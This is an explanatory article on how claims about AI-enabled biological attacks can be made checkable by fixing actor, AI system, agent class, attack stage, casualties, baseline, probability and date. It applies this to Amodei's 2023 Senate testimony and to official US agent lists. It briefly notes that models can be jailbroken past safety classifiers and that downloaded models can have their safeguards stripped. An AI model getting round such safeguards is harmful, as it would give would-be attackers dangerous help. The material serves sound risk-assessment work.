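# Actors, agents, casualties and dates in claims about AI-enabled biological attacks

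## What a checkable threat claim has to state

A biological weapon is a pathogen or toxin together with a means of releasing it on a target. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans states from developing or stockpiling such weapons. Even so, a religious movement contaminated salad bars in the United States in 1984, the Aum Shinrikyo cult attempted anthrax attacks in Japan in 1993, and letters containing anthrax went through the US mail in 2001. In recent years scientists, officials and AI companies have warned that artificial intelligence could make such attacks easier or worse. Their warnings are mostly about large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and biological design tools, which are specialised programs that predict or design proteins and other biological parts.

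The warnings have become more urgent as the models have improved. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that several developers report their tests no longer rule out "high" risks of biological misuse. Its research priorities include clearer threat models, which are descriptions of who might do what, and with which AI capability. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) had listed them as a research priority almost two years earlier.

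A threat claim is a statement that some actor could or will cause biological harm with the help of AI. Such a claim can be true and alarming but impossible to check. Many public warnings contain no checkable threat claim. In *Anticipating Biological Risk*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Batalis (2024) found no shared understanding even of which biological outcomes count as concerning. She argued that without that shared understanding, policymakers struggle to rank threats or test the safeguards against them.

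### The dimensions of a claim

A dimension is one of the things a threat claim can fix. There are eight.

| Dimension | What the claim has to fix | What goes wrong if it stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Who attacks, by actor tier (level of skill and resources): a novice, a trained expert, a funded group or a state programme | A test in which novices fail leaves the claim standing for experts |
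| AI system | The kind of tool, its date, and whether its safeguards are on | A negative result for one model never counts, since another may do better |
| Agent class | A broad group of agents: contagious or non-contagious, known or novel | Readers apply evidence about long-known agents to newly designed ones |
| Attack stage | Planning, acquisition, production or release | Good answers to written questions pass for success in a laboratory |
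| Casualty scale | A number or range of deaths, or of deaths and injuries together | A poisoning that kills nobody and a pandemic both confirm the claim |
| Baseline | What the same actor could do without the AI system | Nobody can separate the AI's contribution from that of a search engine |
| Probability | A number or a range | "Could" fits any chance above zero |
| Date | A day by which the event happens or the capability exists | The claim can always come true later |

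The actor and the AI system in a threat claim are hard to specify separately. In *Informing Threat Awareness at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Biotechnology*, a report from the research organisation MITRE, LaLonde, Tobias and colleagues (2024) set out a grid of four actors and three kinds of agent. The actors are an amateur "dabbler", a terrorist or other violent group, a disgruntled graduate student and a nation state. The agents are traditional (used as weapons before, or naturally suited to it), enhanced (modified to be more dangerous) or novel (not found in nature). LaLonde and colleagues expected chatbots to help the dabbler and the terrorist group with traditional agents, and design tools to help the student and the state with enhanced or novel ones. They were judging the tools of early 2024, and chatbots have changed a great deal since. The grid is still a good reason to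 distrust the phrase "AI helps attackers", because a study of dabblers using chatbots is evidence for only one cell.

Insiders can get around verification and monitoring, so safeguards built into a model do less to stop them (*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, 2026).

The baseline matters because most threat claims are about uplift, which is the increase in an actor's chance of success, or in the harm done, over what the actor could manage without AI. Walsh (2024), in *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI*, formalizes this by describing a risk as a scenario, its probability and its consequence, and comparing each scenario with a second one in which the actor also has AI. AI raises the risk if it increases the probability or the consequence without reducing the other by more. In one comparison, a lone actor has a search engine in the first scenario, and a search engine and a chatbot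 in the second. Walsh thought it reasonable to assume that the chatbot raised the probability, but nobody knew by how much, so a risk manager could not tell whether the increase was acceptable.

Uplift can be a ratio or a difference, and a claim should say which. In an invented example, AI raises a novice's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000, and a state programme's from 50% to 60%. The novice's chance has tripled while the state's has grown by only a fifth, but the state has gained 10 percentage points and the novice 0.02. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* contains a similar warning that states may receive less relative uplift, because they start from a high baseline, while even modest improvements could matter more in absolute terms.

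Casualty scale is easy to confuse with the agent's properties, but deaths also depend on vaccines and treatments, official decisions, people's behavior and even the weather, as Walsh notes. A more severe disease may also provoke a stronger public health response that limits the harm. So saying that AI could help someone design a more dangerous pathogen is not yet a claim about how many people would die.

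### The stages of an attack

Batalis describes deliberate harm as a pathway with two phases. In the planning and design phase, the actor settles on an idea and gathers information. In the physical execution phase, the actor acquires materials and then produces the agent. Release brings the agent into contact with people, and some agents spread between people afterward. Four coarse stages are enough for sorting threat claims: planning, acquisition, production and release. Spread happens after the attacker's work is done, so it fits better under casualty scale. Batalis drew the steps in a line for simplicity, but she cautions that in practice actors go back, repeat steps or take them in a different order.

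The stages matter to a checker because of how their probabilities combine. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, multiply them. In the four-stage version:

P(success) = p(planning) × p(acquisition) × p(production) × p(release)

Each factor is the chance of getting through that stage given that the actor has got through the earlier ones. With invented values of 1/2, 1/5, 1/20 and 1/5, the chance of completing the whole sequence is 1 in 1,000. An AI system that made planning certain to succeed would only double this, to 2 in 1,000, while one that made production certain to succeed would raise it twentyfold. An AI system can add more at stages that leave more room for improvement, and planning probably leaves the least. Walsh's rough ratings follow the same pattern, with high chances of success for the early, informational steps, low ones for making and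 testing an agent, and a medium one for release.

This gives some reassurance about systems that only supply information, though less than the formula suggests. If an actor can choose between several routes through a stage, the chance of passing it is at least as high as for the best single route, so a calculation that counts only one route can be too low. Anterola and colleagues also treat the protection from physical barriers as temporary, because they expect design tools and laboratory automation to weaken those barriers. A claim about "the production stage" therefore needs a date, just as a claim about a model does.

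### Capability, event and conditional claims

A capability claim has the form "a model can help an actor do X". People can test it without waiting for an attack. They use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, and human uplift studies, which compare people who have the model with similar people who have only ordinary tools.

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), proposes a standard for reporting benchmark tests of this sort. Under it, a developer states the type of actor, the misuse vector (a known or a novel pathogen, for instance) and the AI capability of concern. For full marks, the developer also states which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" the capability, whether it chose them before running the test, and what would falsify its conclusions. In one made-up example, novices score 60% on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting.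 A model that scores below 60% very probably lacks the expert skill. A score above 60% is only weak evidence that the model has it, since picking an answer from a list is much easier than helping someone at a lab bench. The same caution applies to the developers in the Singapore document, because saying that tests no longer rule out a high risk is a weaker claim than saying that tests have found one.

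Event claims have the form "an attack of size Y will occur by date Z". In principle they are the easiest to settle, since one has only to wait. Evidence available before the date is another matter. Anterola and colleagues write the expected yearly harm from a given kind of attack as

E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h the harm from a success. Capability tests bear mainly on P. They give no count of the people who want to try. For computer crime, analysts can check all three quantities against breach reports and similar records. For biology they have almost nothing to check against, because the base rate of successful, sophisticated attacks in the modern era is effectively zero. The numbers that go into the formula are structured expert judgement, and nobody can test them against attacks that never happened.

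Years without a large attack are also weak evidence of how likely one is. A decade without one has a probability of about 90% if the true chance is 1% a year, and about 99% if it is 0.1% a year. Ten years without an attack should therefore barely shift anyone from one estimate to the other, even though the two differ by a factor of ten.

Some claims are conditional: "if models reach X, the risk rises to P". The capability thresholds in AI companies' safety policies are based on claims like this. A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a developer says it must have stronger safeguards. The two halves of a conditional claim need different evidence. Evaluations can show whether a model has reached X. Judging whether the risk then rises to P requires expert elicitation, the structured questioning of specialists, and stage-by-stage models like the one above. Showing that today's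 models fall short of X does not refute the claim, which stays untested unless a model reaches X.

A threat claim is hard to check if one of its terms is vague. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has a threshold for models that could "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to obtain and use chemical or biological weapons. According to Anterola and colleagues, the company wrote in April 2026 that it was hard to be confident whether a model had crossed this threshold. If the company that set the threshold cannot tell, an outside checker is unlikely to be able to.

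### Nesting

Every attack that kills at least 100,000 people also kills at least 100. The chance of an attack with at least 100 deaths can therefore never be lower than the chance of one with at least 100,000:

P(at least 100 deaths) ≥ P(at least 100,000 deaths)

Widening any of the other dimensions of an event claim also raises its probability or leaves it unchanged. An attack by anyone is at least as likely as an attack by a novice, an attack by 2040 is at least as likely as one by 2030, and an attack with any agent is at least as likely as one with a contagious agent. Adding a condition can't make the event more likely, even if the extra detail makes the claim sound more convincing. "With the help of AI" is such a condition, so an AI-assisted attack can be no more likely than an attack of the same size with or without AI.

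A more specific claim is less likely to come true but easier to test. Someone might predict only that "there will be an AI-enabled biological attack". If a person then poisons a few colleagues and turns out to have asked a chatbot one question beforehand, people could argue for years about whether the prediction came true. Stating a minimum number of deaths, a date and a definition of "AI-enabled" leaves much less to argue about.

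Nesting also explains some apparent disagreements. If one forecaster gives a 5% probability to an attack that kills at least 100 people by 2030, and another gives 1% to an attack that kills at least 100,000 by the same year, they may hold the same view. But a single forecaster who gives the higher threshold the higher probability has made a mistake, whatever the evidence, because any attack that kills at least 100,000 people also kills at least 100.

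The rule covers minimums but not separate bands. "Between 100 and 1,000 deaths" does not contain "at least 100,000 deaths", so either could be more likely. The rule also does not cover uplift. AI might leave the number of attacks with at least 100 deaths unchanged while making some of them far deadlier. Uplift would then be zero for the claim about at least 100 deaths and positive for a narrower claim with a higher minimum. Nor does the rule apply to the "if" half of a conditional claim. "If a model reaches X and anyone can download it" is narrower than "if a model reaches X", yet the risk that follows may well be higher, because people who download a model can strip out its safeguards.

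### A worked example

Take an invented sentence of a familiar type: "AI could soon help terrorists make bioweapons." Almost every word in it leaves a dimension open.

"AI" might mean a chatbot or a design tool, so let it be the leading chatbots of mid-2025 with their safety filters off. "Terrorists" covers everyone from a loner to a well-funded organisation; let it be novices, people with little laboratory experience who work without expert guidance. For "bioweapons", take a known virus. "Make" points to the production stage. That choice leaves the casualty scale empty, since production alone kills nobody, and any death toll would need a further claim about release. "Help" calls for a baseline and an amount: the internet without chatbots, and a chance of success at least three times as high. "Could" then turns into a success rate that someone can measure, and "soon" into the summer of 2025.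 The first completion reads:

*In the summer of 2025, novices with the leading chatbots were at least three times as likely to complete the core laboratory work of producing a known virus within eight weeks as novices with only the internet.*

For the second completion, keep the novices and the baseline, but move from production to the kind of planning that people do at a computer, ask for only a doubling, and set the date at early 2026:

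*By early 2026, novices with chatbots gave at least twice as many correct answers on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet.*

Both are fair readings of the original sentence, and there is evidence on each. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices worked for eight weeks on laboratory tasks modelled on virus production. The core sequence was completed by 4 of the 77 novices with chatbots (5.2%) and 5 of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). A threefold advantage lies outside that interval, so the trial counts against the first reading.

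On computer-based tasks, by contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, which supports the second completion. Anyone who accepts both studies has to doubt the first completion and believe the second, but the original sentence did not specify which was meant. The studies do not contradict each other because they measured different stages, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* advises against directly comparing uplift estimates from such different kinds of study.

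The size of the claimed uplift matters as much as the stage. If the first completion had specified an advantage of 1.3 times, the trial could not have settled it. Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later pooled the results across tasks and estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The lack of a significant difference therefore does not show that chatbots gave no help. Chatbot users also tended to get further through the procedures, even when they did not finish.

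The trial's results also don't extend to other actors or later systems. Most of the participants were undergraduates, and none were terrorists. Making the same claim about the models of late 2026 would require a new trial. Neither study could settle an event claim, such as that a group without state backing will use a chatbot's help to kill at least 100 people with a biological agent before 2031.

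### Details that also help an attacker

Filling in the blanks made the sentence easier to check, and neither completion would be much use to someone planning an attack. An attacker would learn very little from a date or a minimum number of deaths, but could learn more from a particular agent named together with the exact point at which attempts to produce it fail.

Some of the details needed to check a threat claim could also help an attacker. In their reporting standard, McCaslin and colleagues advise developers to leave sensitive details out of public reports and give them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, which then confirms in the report that it has seen them. Only people with access to those details can then check the claim. Every dimension of a claim therefore raises the questions of whether a checker needs it and whether stating it in public would also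 help an attacker.

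## A warning to the US Senate in 2023 and its possible readings

On 25 July 2023 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, testified about AI regulation before a subcommittee of the US Senate's Judiciary Committee. Anthropic had just spent six months studying, with biosecurity experts, whether language models could help people misuse biology. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), he described the findings "at a very coarse level of detail" and offered senators a private briefing on the rest.

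Amodei wrote that some steps towards causing biological harm take knowledge that nobody can find on Google or in textbooks, and that the AI systems of 2023 could fill in some of these steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". He warned that a "straightforward extrapolation" to the systems that Anthropic expected "in 2-3 years" suggested "a substantial risk" that, without suitable guardrails, AI would "fill in all the missing pieces". Many more people could then have "the technical capability to conduct a large-scale biological attack".

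### The wording, dimension by dimension

The date, which looks like the firmest part of the warning, applies only to the AI systems. Two to three years from the hearing is July 2025 to July 2026, a period that has now passed. Amodei gave no date by which more people would be able to attack, or for an attack itself.

He did not name the systems either. The study was about language models, so the leading language models of 2025 and 2026 are the natural candidates, and the condition about guardrails points to models whose safeguards are missing or fail. Earlier in the testimony Amodei had described the pace of progress with a rough formula:

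power of an AI system ≈ number of chips × speed of the chips × efficiency of the algorithms

He estimated that the first factor multiplied by 2 to 5 each year, the second doubled every one to two years, and the third doubled about once a year. Together, these rates give growth of roughly 6 to 20 times a year, or 30 to 8,000 times over two to three years. The public text gives no rule for converting this growth into the number of missing steps a model could fill in, so that number could not be worked out even from an exact growth figure.

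Amodei warned that AI could widen the range of people able to carry out a biological attack beyond those with "a high level of specialized expertise", but he did not say how much less expertise they would need. The range would be far wider if AI enabled every trained biologist who lacks that particular expertise, and wider still if it enabled everyone who owns a phone. He also worried that bad actors might build their own AI from scratch, steal a model, or adapt an open-source one. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told the same hearing that building a leading model takes a great deal of money, while adapting a public one is very cheap.

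The missing steps are part of "production processes", so the evidence concerns production, mainly the knowledge it requires. The warning, however, ends with the capability to conduct an attack, which also requires acquisition and release.

Amodei did not say what class of agent he meant or how many people might die. "Large-scale" may suggest a contagious agent, since Anthropic's Frontier Red Team has pointed out that the effects of an attack with a virus could spread far beyond the first target. But a wide release of a non-contagious agent could also count as large-scale.

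The baseline is an actor with Google and textbooks but no AI, and Amodei did not estimate how often such an actor would succeed. He also put no numbers on the two parts of the probability, the "substantial risk" that models reach the level and the "could" for what follows if they do. The chance of both would be 15% if the first meant 30% and the second 50%, but 1% if each meant 10%.

News reports added specifics and certainty that the written testimony lacks. Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023) said AI could help "otherwise unskilled malevolent actors", which specifies the actors' skill level. The Washington Times (2023) reported that new AI tools "will fuel the proliferation of bioweapons", which changes "could" to "will". The Indianapolis Business Journal's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons*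 mentioned "dangerous virus strains" in "as little as two years", which adds a class of agent and gives only the short end of the range.

### Three readings

One reading is about models:

*By July 2026, leading language models without safeguards can supply all the knowledge for a biological attack that search engines and textbooks lack.*

Another is about people:

*By July 2026, far more people are able to carry out a large-scale biological attack than in July 2023.*

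The last is about an event:

*By July 2026, someone has carried out a large-scale biological attack with the help of AI.*

The first could be true and the second false if safeguards keep the knowledge from users, or if users have the knowledge but still fail in the laboratory. The second could be true and the third false if people who are able to attack do not want to.

The reading about models has the most evidence, though much of it comes from Amodei and his company. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 showed models "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stronger protections for this reason. He thought models were approaching, or might already have reached, the knowledge needed to create and release biological weapons from start to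 finish. Some other developers also can no longer rule out high risks.

So the models went a long way in the direction Amodei had predicted. But six months before the window closed he still wrote "approaching", and in April 2026 Anthropic was still unsure about its own threshold. On this reading, the warning was right about the trend, but it remains unproven that the models filled in "all" the missing pieces.

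The evidence for the reading about people is indirect, because nobody counts the people who could carry out an attack. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that models without safeguards were probably nearing the point where they could guide someone with a science or engineering degree, but no biology degree, through the whole process. Such people far outnumber virologists. The laboratory trial described above counts against this reading for novices, but it provides little evidence about people with some training.

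Safeguards also matter more under this reading, because it is about what people can do with the models available to them. Anthropic runs a classifier, a program that detects and blocks outputs related to biological weapons. But Amodei wrote that people can "jailbreak" any model, or trick it into ignoring its safeguards, and that some companies have no such classifier. The range of capable actors may also have widened for reasons unrelated to AI. Anthropic's red team noted that advances elsewhere in biotechnology may have lowered some of the material barriers, so even a full count of capable people would not show how much of the increase was due to AI.

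No AI-enabled biological attack is publicly known as of October 2026, so if the testimony forecast an attack by July 2026, it was wrong. In his January essay, Amodei wrote that people had already used language models in attacks, but not in biological ones. In a mid-year post, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that biological risks "may soon follow" cybersecurity risks.

But the written text does not forecast an attack. The "2-3 years" refers to the AI systems, and the sentence about actors concerns their "technical capability" and does not mention their intentions. The text best supports the reading about models, with the reading about people as a possible consequence.

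Other passages make the event reading understandable. Amodei opened by promising to discuss "extraordinarily grave threats to US national security" over the next two to three years, which a listener could easily take as a forecast of events. His spoken version was also stronger than the written one. According to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), he left the condition about guardrails out of his opening statement and spoke of AI "enabling many more actors to carry out large-scale biological attacks", which fits the reading about people better. Later, answering a question, he called the biological risks "likely to come in 2 to 3 years". "Likely" is stronger than "substantial risk", although a risk can arrive without an attack following.

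### The case for and against the wording

Amodei wanted the senators to require safety tests before companies release new models and to fund research on how to test. A conditional warning suits that purpose because legislators can act on the condition. But if governments and companies install good guardrails and no attack follows, nobody can tell whether the guardrails worked or the danger was never there.

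Amodei was also limited in what he could say in public, because a list of the missing steps would have shown an attacker where to look for help. And he may not have known enough to be precise. In his mid-2026 post, he wrote that in 2023 and 2024 it was less clear what form the risks would take and how best to test for them.

The case against the wording is that each hedge is reasonable by itself, but together they leave no result that could clearly refute the warning. If the models of mid-2026 had turned out to be useless to attackers, the warning could still have been right, because a "substantial risk" need not come true. Amodei had also written only that AI "could" widen the range of people able to attack, which allows for models that had the knowledge but left that range unchanged. And if companies had added guardrails, the warning's condition would not have been met.

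Some results would still have counted against the warning, but only slightly. In an invented example, one person reads "substantial" as 30%, a sceptic puts the chance at 3%, and an observer thinks the two views are equally likely to be right. If the models fall short of the level in the warning, the observer's confidence in the 30% view should fall from 50% to about 42%. If they reach it, that confidence should rise to about 91%. The observer cannot calculate either change without a number for "substantial".

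Secrecy is a good reason to leave out the agent and the missing steps, but a poor one to leave out a probability, a minimum number of deaths or an actor tier. Amodei could have expressed his uncertainty as a range. An invented sentence shows what was possible in public:

*We put the chance at 20% to 40% that by July 2026 a leading model without safeguards will at least double the rate at which science graduates with no biology training pass a supervised laboratory test.*

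This gives away no more about biology than the testimony did, and a trial could show whether the models had reached the stated level.

The gaps also affected the argument with sceptics. In the 2026 essay, Amodei says they first objected that Google already had all the necessary information, and later that models could explain theory but could not help anyone obtain a weapon. He describes the change as a retreat, but the first objection is about the baseline and the second about the attack stage, and he had not fully specified either in 2023. If he had, both sides would have known in advance what would settle the matter.

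### The 2026 restatement

Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Fortune (2026) puts at 20,000 words, specifies several details that the Senate warning left open. The main actor is now a "disturbed loner" of average ability, and ideologically motivated terrorists are a second concern. Amodei distinguishes contagious agents from others and notes that the best-known attacks by skilled individuals and groups did not use contagious ones. AI would help with design, production and release by giving interactive guidance over weeks or months, which he compares to technical support for someone who is bad with computers. Casualties are "potentially in the millions or more".

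Amodei defines the AI system more clearly than before, describing "powerful AI" at length as a system that outperforms Nobel Prize winners in most relevant fields and works alone on tasks for days or weeks. But his evidence on biology comes from models that fall well short of this, so it is less clear than before which kind of system he means, and readers have to check each sentence.

There is now also a figure for uplift, the "doubling or tripling" of the chance of success. It is a ratio with no stated baseline, so the absolute increase is unspecified.

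The largest addition is motive, which the 2023 warning did not discuss. Amodei argues that people who want to kill at random usually lack the skill to release a plague, while people with the skill usually have careers and a lot to lose, and that AI could give the would-be killers the skill they lack. He acknowledges evidence that many terrorists are fairly well educated, but answers that only able people can succeed at difficult attacks today, so the less able do not appear among successful attackers.

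He also raises what he considers the best objection to his own view: people who could attack may not choose to. The work takes months, the attacker may catch the disease, and it is hard to aim at particular victims. He calls this "very flimsy protection", because "added up across millions of people and a few years of time" the risk of a major attack becomes serious. If each of n people has the same small chance p of carrying out such an attack in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one attack in t years is

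P(at least one attack) = 1 − (1 − p)^(n × t)

With a million people over three years, a yearly chance p of 1 in 100 million per person gives about a 3% chance of at least one attack. If p is 1 in a million, the chance is about 95%. Adding up across millions of people therefore produces a serious risk only if p is large enough. The value of p depends on how often people with the ability would attack, which the objection puts in doubt and Amodei does not estimate.

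The essay therefore comes closer to an event claim than the testimony did, but it has no overall probability or deadline. Amodei would bet against attacks starting as soon as they become widely possible, but he expects that if there is an easy way to kill millions, someone will use it "sooner or later". Near the start, he warns that nothing in the essay "is intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood".

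## Official categories of biological agents

Anyone specifying the agent class in a threat claim can use an official list, since the names on it are already public. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sorts agents into Categories A, B and C. Rotz, Khan and colleagues (2002) explain in *Public Health Assessment of Potential Biological Terrorism Agents* that the CDC drew up the categories after Congress began an effort in 1999 to prepare the health system for biological terrorism.

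### How CDC sorted the agents

In June 1999 specialists in infectious disease and public health met for two days with intelligence and law enforcement officials. They went through existing lists, including a military one and one for export control, and participants with security clearance also reviewed intelligence on suspected threats. They then picked the agents that they thought most dangerous to civilians, using four criteria:

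- public health impact, meaning illness and death;
- potential for delivery to large populations, which includes how stable the agent is, whether someone could mass-produce and distribute it, and whether it passes from person to person;
- public perception, meaning fear and possible civil disruption;
- special preparedness needs, such as stockpiles, surveillance and diagnostic tests.

This first selection was subjective. CDC staff then looked for objective indicators under each criterion, rated most agents from zero to three plus signs on each criterion, and assigned the categories based on the ratings as a whole.

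The six entries in Category A are smallpox, anthrax, plague, botulism, tularemia and the viral haemorrhagic fevers, such as Ebola. According to Rotz and colleagues, these have the greatest potential for mass casualties, and most require broad preparation. Category B agents, which include several threats to food and water, generally cause less illness and death and need fewer special measures. Category C is for agents that did not seem to be a high risk at the time but might become one. CDC's web page *Bioterrorism Agents/Diseases* describes them as emerging pathogens that someone could engineer for mass dissemination in the future, and gives Nipah virus and hantavirus as examples.

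Some Category B agents are rated as deadly as, or deadlier than, some in Category A. Glanders, a bacterial disease mainly of horses that people can also catch, has the same ratings as botulism for illness, death, delivery and spread between people. Botulism is in Category A and glanders in Category B because botulism scored higher on public perception and preparedness needs. Glanders also has a higher rating for deaths than tularemia, which is in Category A. The web page's short definition of Category B, which mentions "low mortality rates", is therefore a simplification.

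An agent's category can also change while the agent stays the same, because the category depends partly on US medical stockpiles. Rotz and colleagues expected the rating for smallpox to fall once the country had enough vaccine and better diagnostic tests.

CDC's ranking leaves out genetically engineered agents and likelihood of use, both of which matter a great deal for claims about AI. The participants considered engineered agents but did not rank them, because nobody could predict what such agents would be like or which specific preparations they would need. The participants also had no information on whether attackers were more likely to use one agent than another. Some later writers have ranked the same diseases by likelihood, but CDC's process does not support any such order. For example, *From pandemics to preparedness*, a review of biosecurity threats, lists the six Category A diseases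 "in decreasing order of probability".

### The Select Agent list and Tier 1

The Select Agent list is a legal tool for controlling laboratories. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *About Us* page, a microbiologist was convicted of fraud in the mid-1990s after he misrepresented why he was buying plague bacteria. Congress ordered a list of dangerous agents and rules for transferring them in 1996, and demanded stronger oversight after the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people. The program now regulates who may possess, use and transfer 63 agents and toxins, and 230 organisations were registered with it in 2024. According to the program's *FAQ*, the law requires officials considering an agent for the human list to weigh its effect on health, how contagious it is, how it reaches people, and which treatments and vaccines exist. Anyone who knowingly possesses a listed agent without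 registration can go to prison for up to five years.

Since 2012 some of these agents have belonged to Tier 1, which has extra requirements such as more physical barriers and continuing checks on staff. Tier 1 is for the agents that pose the greatest risk of deliberate misuse and could either kill or injure very many people *or* badly damage the economy, essential infrastructure or the public's trust. An agent can therefore be in Tier 1 without threatening human life. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Select Agents and Toxins List* includes two livestock viruses in Tier 1, alongside smallpox and botulinum toxin.

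The two systems often disagree, as a few entries show:

| Agent or disease | CDC category | Select Agent list |
|---|---|---|
| Smallpox | A | Tier 1 |
| Botulinum toxin | A | Tier 1 |
| Lassa fever | A | Listed, not Tier 1 |
| Glanders | B | Tier 1 |
| *Salmonella* | B | Not listed |
| Nipah virus | C | Tier 1 |
| Foot-and-mouth disease | None | Tier 1 |

These differences come from the two systems' separate purposes, not from disagreement about the threat. CDC was deciding what hospitals and health departments should prepare for, while the program determines which laboratory work needs special controls.

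For the same reason, changes to the Select Agent list are poor evidence that a threat has grown or shrunk. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List* (2024) announced that five agents would come off the list in January 2025. The US Department of Agriculture's animal and plant health service said that lifting the regulatory barriers would help research on vaccines and diagnostics (APHIS, 2024). Agents can also stay on the list too long. Wells, Grisham and Parker (2025), in *Trimming tiers*, found no public criteria for removing an agent from Tier 1, and the government has changed the tier's membership only twice, each time by adding an agent. They argue that some agents probably remain on the list because of old weapons programmes, even though sanitation and medicine now work well against them.

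### Coarser divisions

A public claim may not need to name an agent. *Modeling and Data Working Group Biological Scenario Analysis* (2016), a draft from FEMA, the US disaster-response agency, sorts biological incidents by broad characteristics that affect the response, such as whether the agent is contagious and whether it is already known. Similar categories can work for threat claims if each one narrows the possible harm.

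**Contagious or non-contagious.** This division does the most to settle the casualty scale. After a release of a non-contagious agent, people fall ill in a single cluster once the incubation period has passed. In simple terms,

deaths = people exposed × share who fall ill × share of the ill who die

Since neither share can exceed 1, deaths cannot exceed the number of people exposed. A contagious agent has no such ceiling, because, as FEMA notes, infections keep coming in waves until someone brings transmission under control. If C people fall ill at first and each case infects R others on average, the total number of cases after n further rounds of infection is

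C × (1 + R + R² + … + Rⁿ)

Suppose C is 10 and n is 10. If R is 2, there are 20,470 cases, but if R is 0.5, there are about 20. With a death rate of 1%, the first outbreak kills about 205 people and the second probably kills nobody. Both agents are contagious, so the label "contagious" doesn't show how easily an agent spreads. It also doesn't show how severe the disease is or how people respond. Nor does it rank attacks by deaths, because a non-contagious agent that reaches a large crowd could kill far more people than a contagious one that dies out.

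The boundary between contagious and non-contagious agents is also not sharp. FEMA calls an agent contagious if it passes between people through casual contact. This excludes diseases carried by insects, although they also spread through a population over time. CDC gave smallpox its highest rating for spread between people, plague a lower one and the haemorrhagic fevers a lower one still. The other three entries in Category A (anthrax, botulism and tularemia) scored zero, so half of the entries are agents that harm only the people first exposed.

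**Living agent or toxin.** A toxin is a poison that a living thing produces. It does not multiply in the body or pass from one victim to the next, so deaths cannot exceed the number of people exposed to it. That number could be one person at a dinner table or everyone who eats a contaminated product. The term "living agent", which is loose because it normally includes viruses, is much less informative about spread. Anthrax and smallpox are both living agents, but only smallpox spreads readily between people.

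The division between known and novel agents mostly reflects how much evidence there is. Officials may have historical data, models, diagnostic tests and treatments for a well-studied agent. According to FEMA, they will have no specific predictive models for an unknown one and will depend on case reports as the incident unfolds. The range of casualty estimates is therefore wider for a novel agent, but not necessarily higher, since the agent may turn out to be weak.

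"Novel" also covers very different kinds of agent. A presidential directive printed in the *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (2007) has traditional and enhanced agents, much like those in the grid by LaLonde and colleagues, and two further classes. Emerging agents were previously unrecognised and may be natural, while advanced agents are novel and artificially engineered. A new virus from an animal market and one from a laboratory are both "novel", but only the second requires someone able to design it. For claims about AI, this difference matters more than novelty itself, and a public claim can show which kind it means by using the word "emerging" or "advanced".

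*Biological Attack*, a fact sheet for journalists from the National Academies and the U.S. Department of Homeland Security, separates agricultural threats from human pathogens and toxins. Without this division, a reader may mistake a contagious agent that spreads only among cattle for a threat to human life. The fact sheet describes the main harm from an agricultural attack as economic, because movement and exports of livestock or crops may stop. A claim about such an attack therefore needs to give the loss in money or food rather than a death toll. Some agents, including anthrax and Nipah virus, threaten both people and animals, and the Select Agent list puts these in a separate "overlap" group.

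The phrase "a known agent that spreads between people" combines three of these divisions without naming a species. It does not specify the death toll, but it lets a checker see which kinds of evidence apply without giving an attacker any information.

### A toxin and a virus in the same claim

The invented claim "AI could help someone attack with a Category A agent" covers both botulinum toxin and smallpox. If an attack exposed 1,000 people to the toxin, between 0 and 1,000 would die. With smallpox, which is contagious, the number of deaths could also be 0 if doctors isolated the first patients in time, but it could go far beyond 1,000 if they didn't. A range that covers both agents has to run from no deaths to the toll of a pandemic, which is badly misleading for the toxin because it could kill at most the 1,000 people exposed.

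Averaging the deaths from the two attacks does not help. If the attacks are equally likely, and the toxin attack would kill 100 people and the other a million, the expected number of deaths is 500,050, but neither attack would kill close to that many. The toxin accounts for half of the attacks but almost none of the expected deaths, so evidence that AI helps with toxins would be of little use in estimating the total.

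It is better to make two claims, each with its own range. Stating a minimum number of deaths also helps, because a non-contagious agent can kill at least 100,000 people only if the release reaches at least that many. Anyone who makes such a claim about a toxin has to explain how so many people would be exposed.

### Objections to the lists

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Background on Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) cites CDC's categories as an early example of an assessment that focuses on consequences and worst cases. It argues that such assessments usually pay little or no attention to adversaries' capabilities and intentions. CDC did consider whether someone could mass-produce and distribute an agent, and the twenty criteria for Tier 1 include how easily someone could obtain it. But these criteria rate the agent without specifying an actor, so the rating is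 the same for a lone amateur as for a state programme. The attackers who contaminated the Oregon salad bars in 1984 used *Salmonella*, which is in Category B and not on the Select Agent list. One case proves little, but it illustrates that attackers don't necessarily use the agents ranked highest on official lists.

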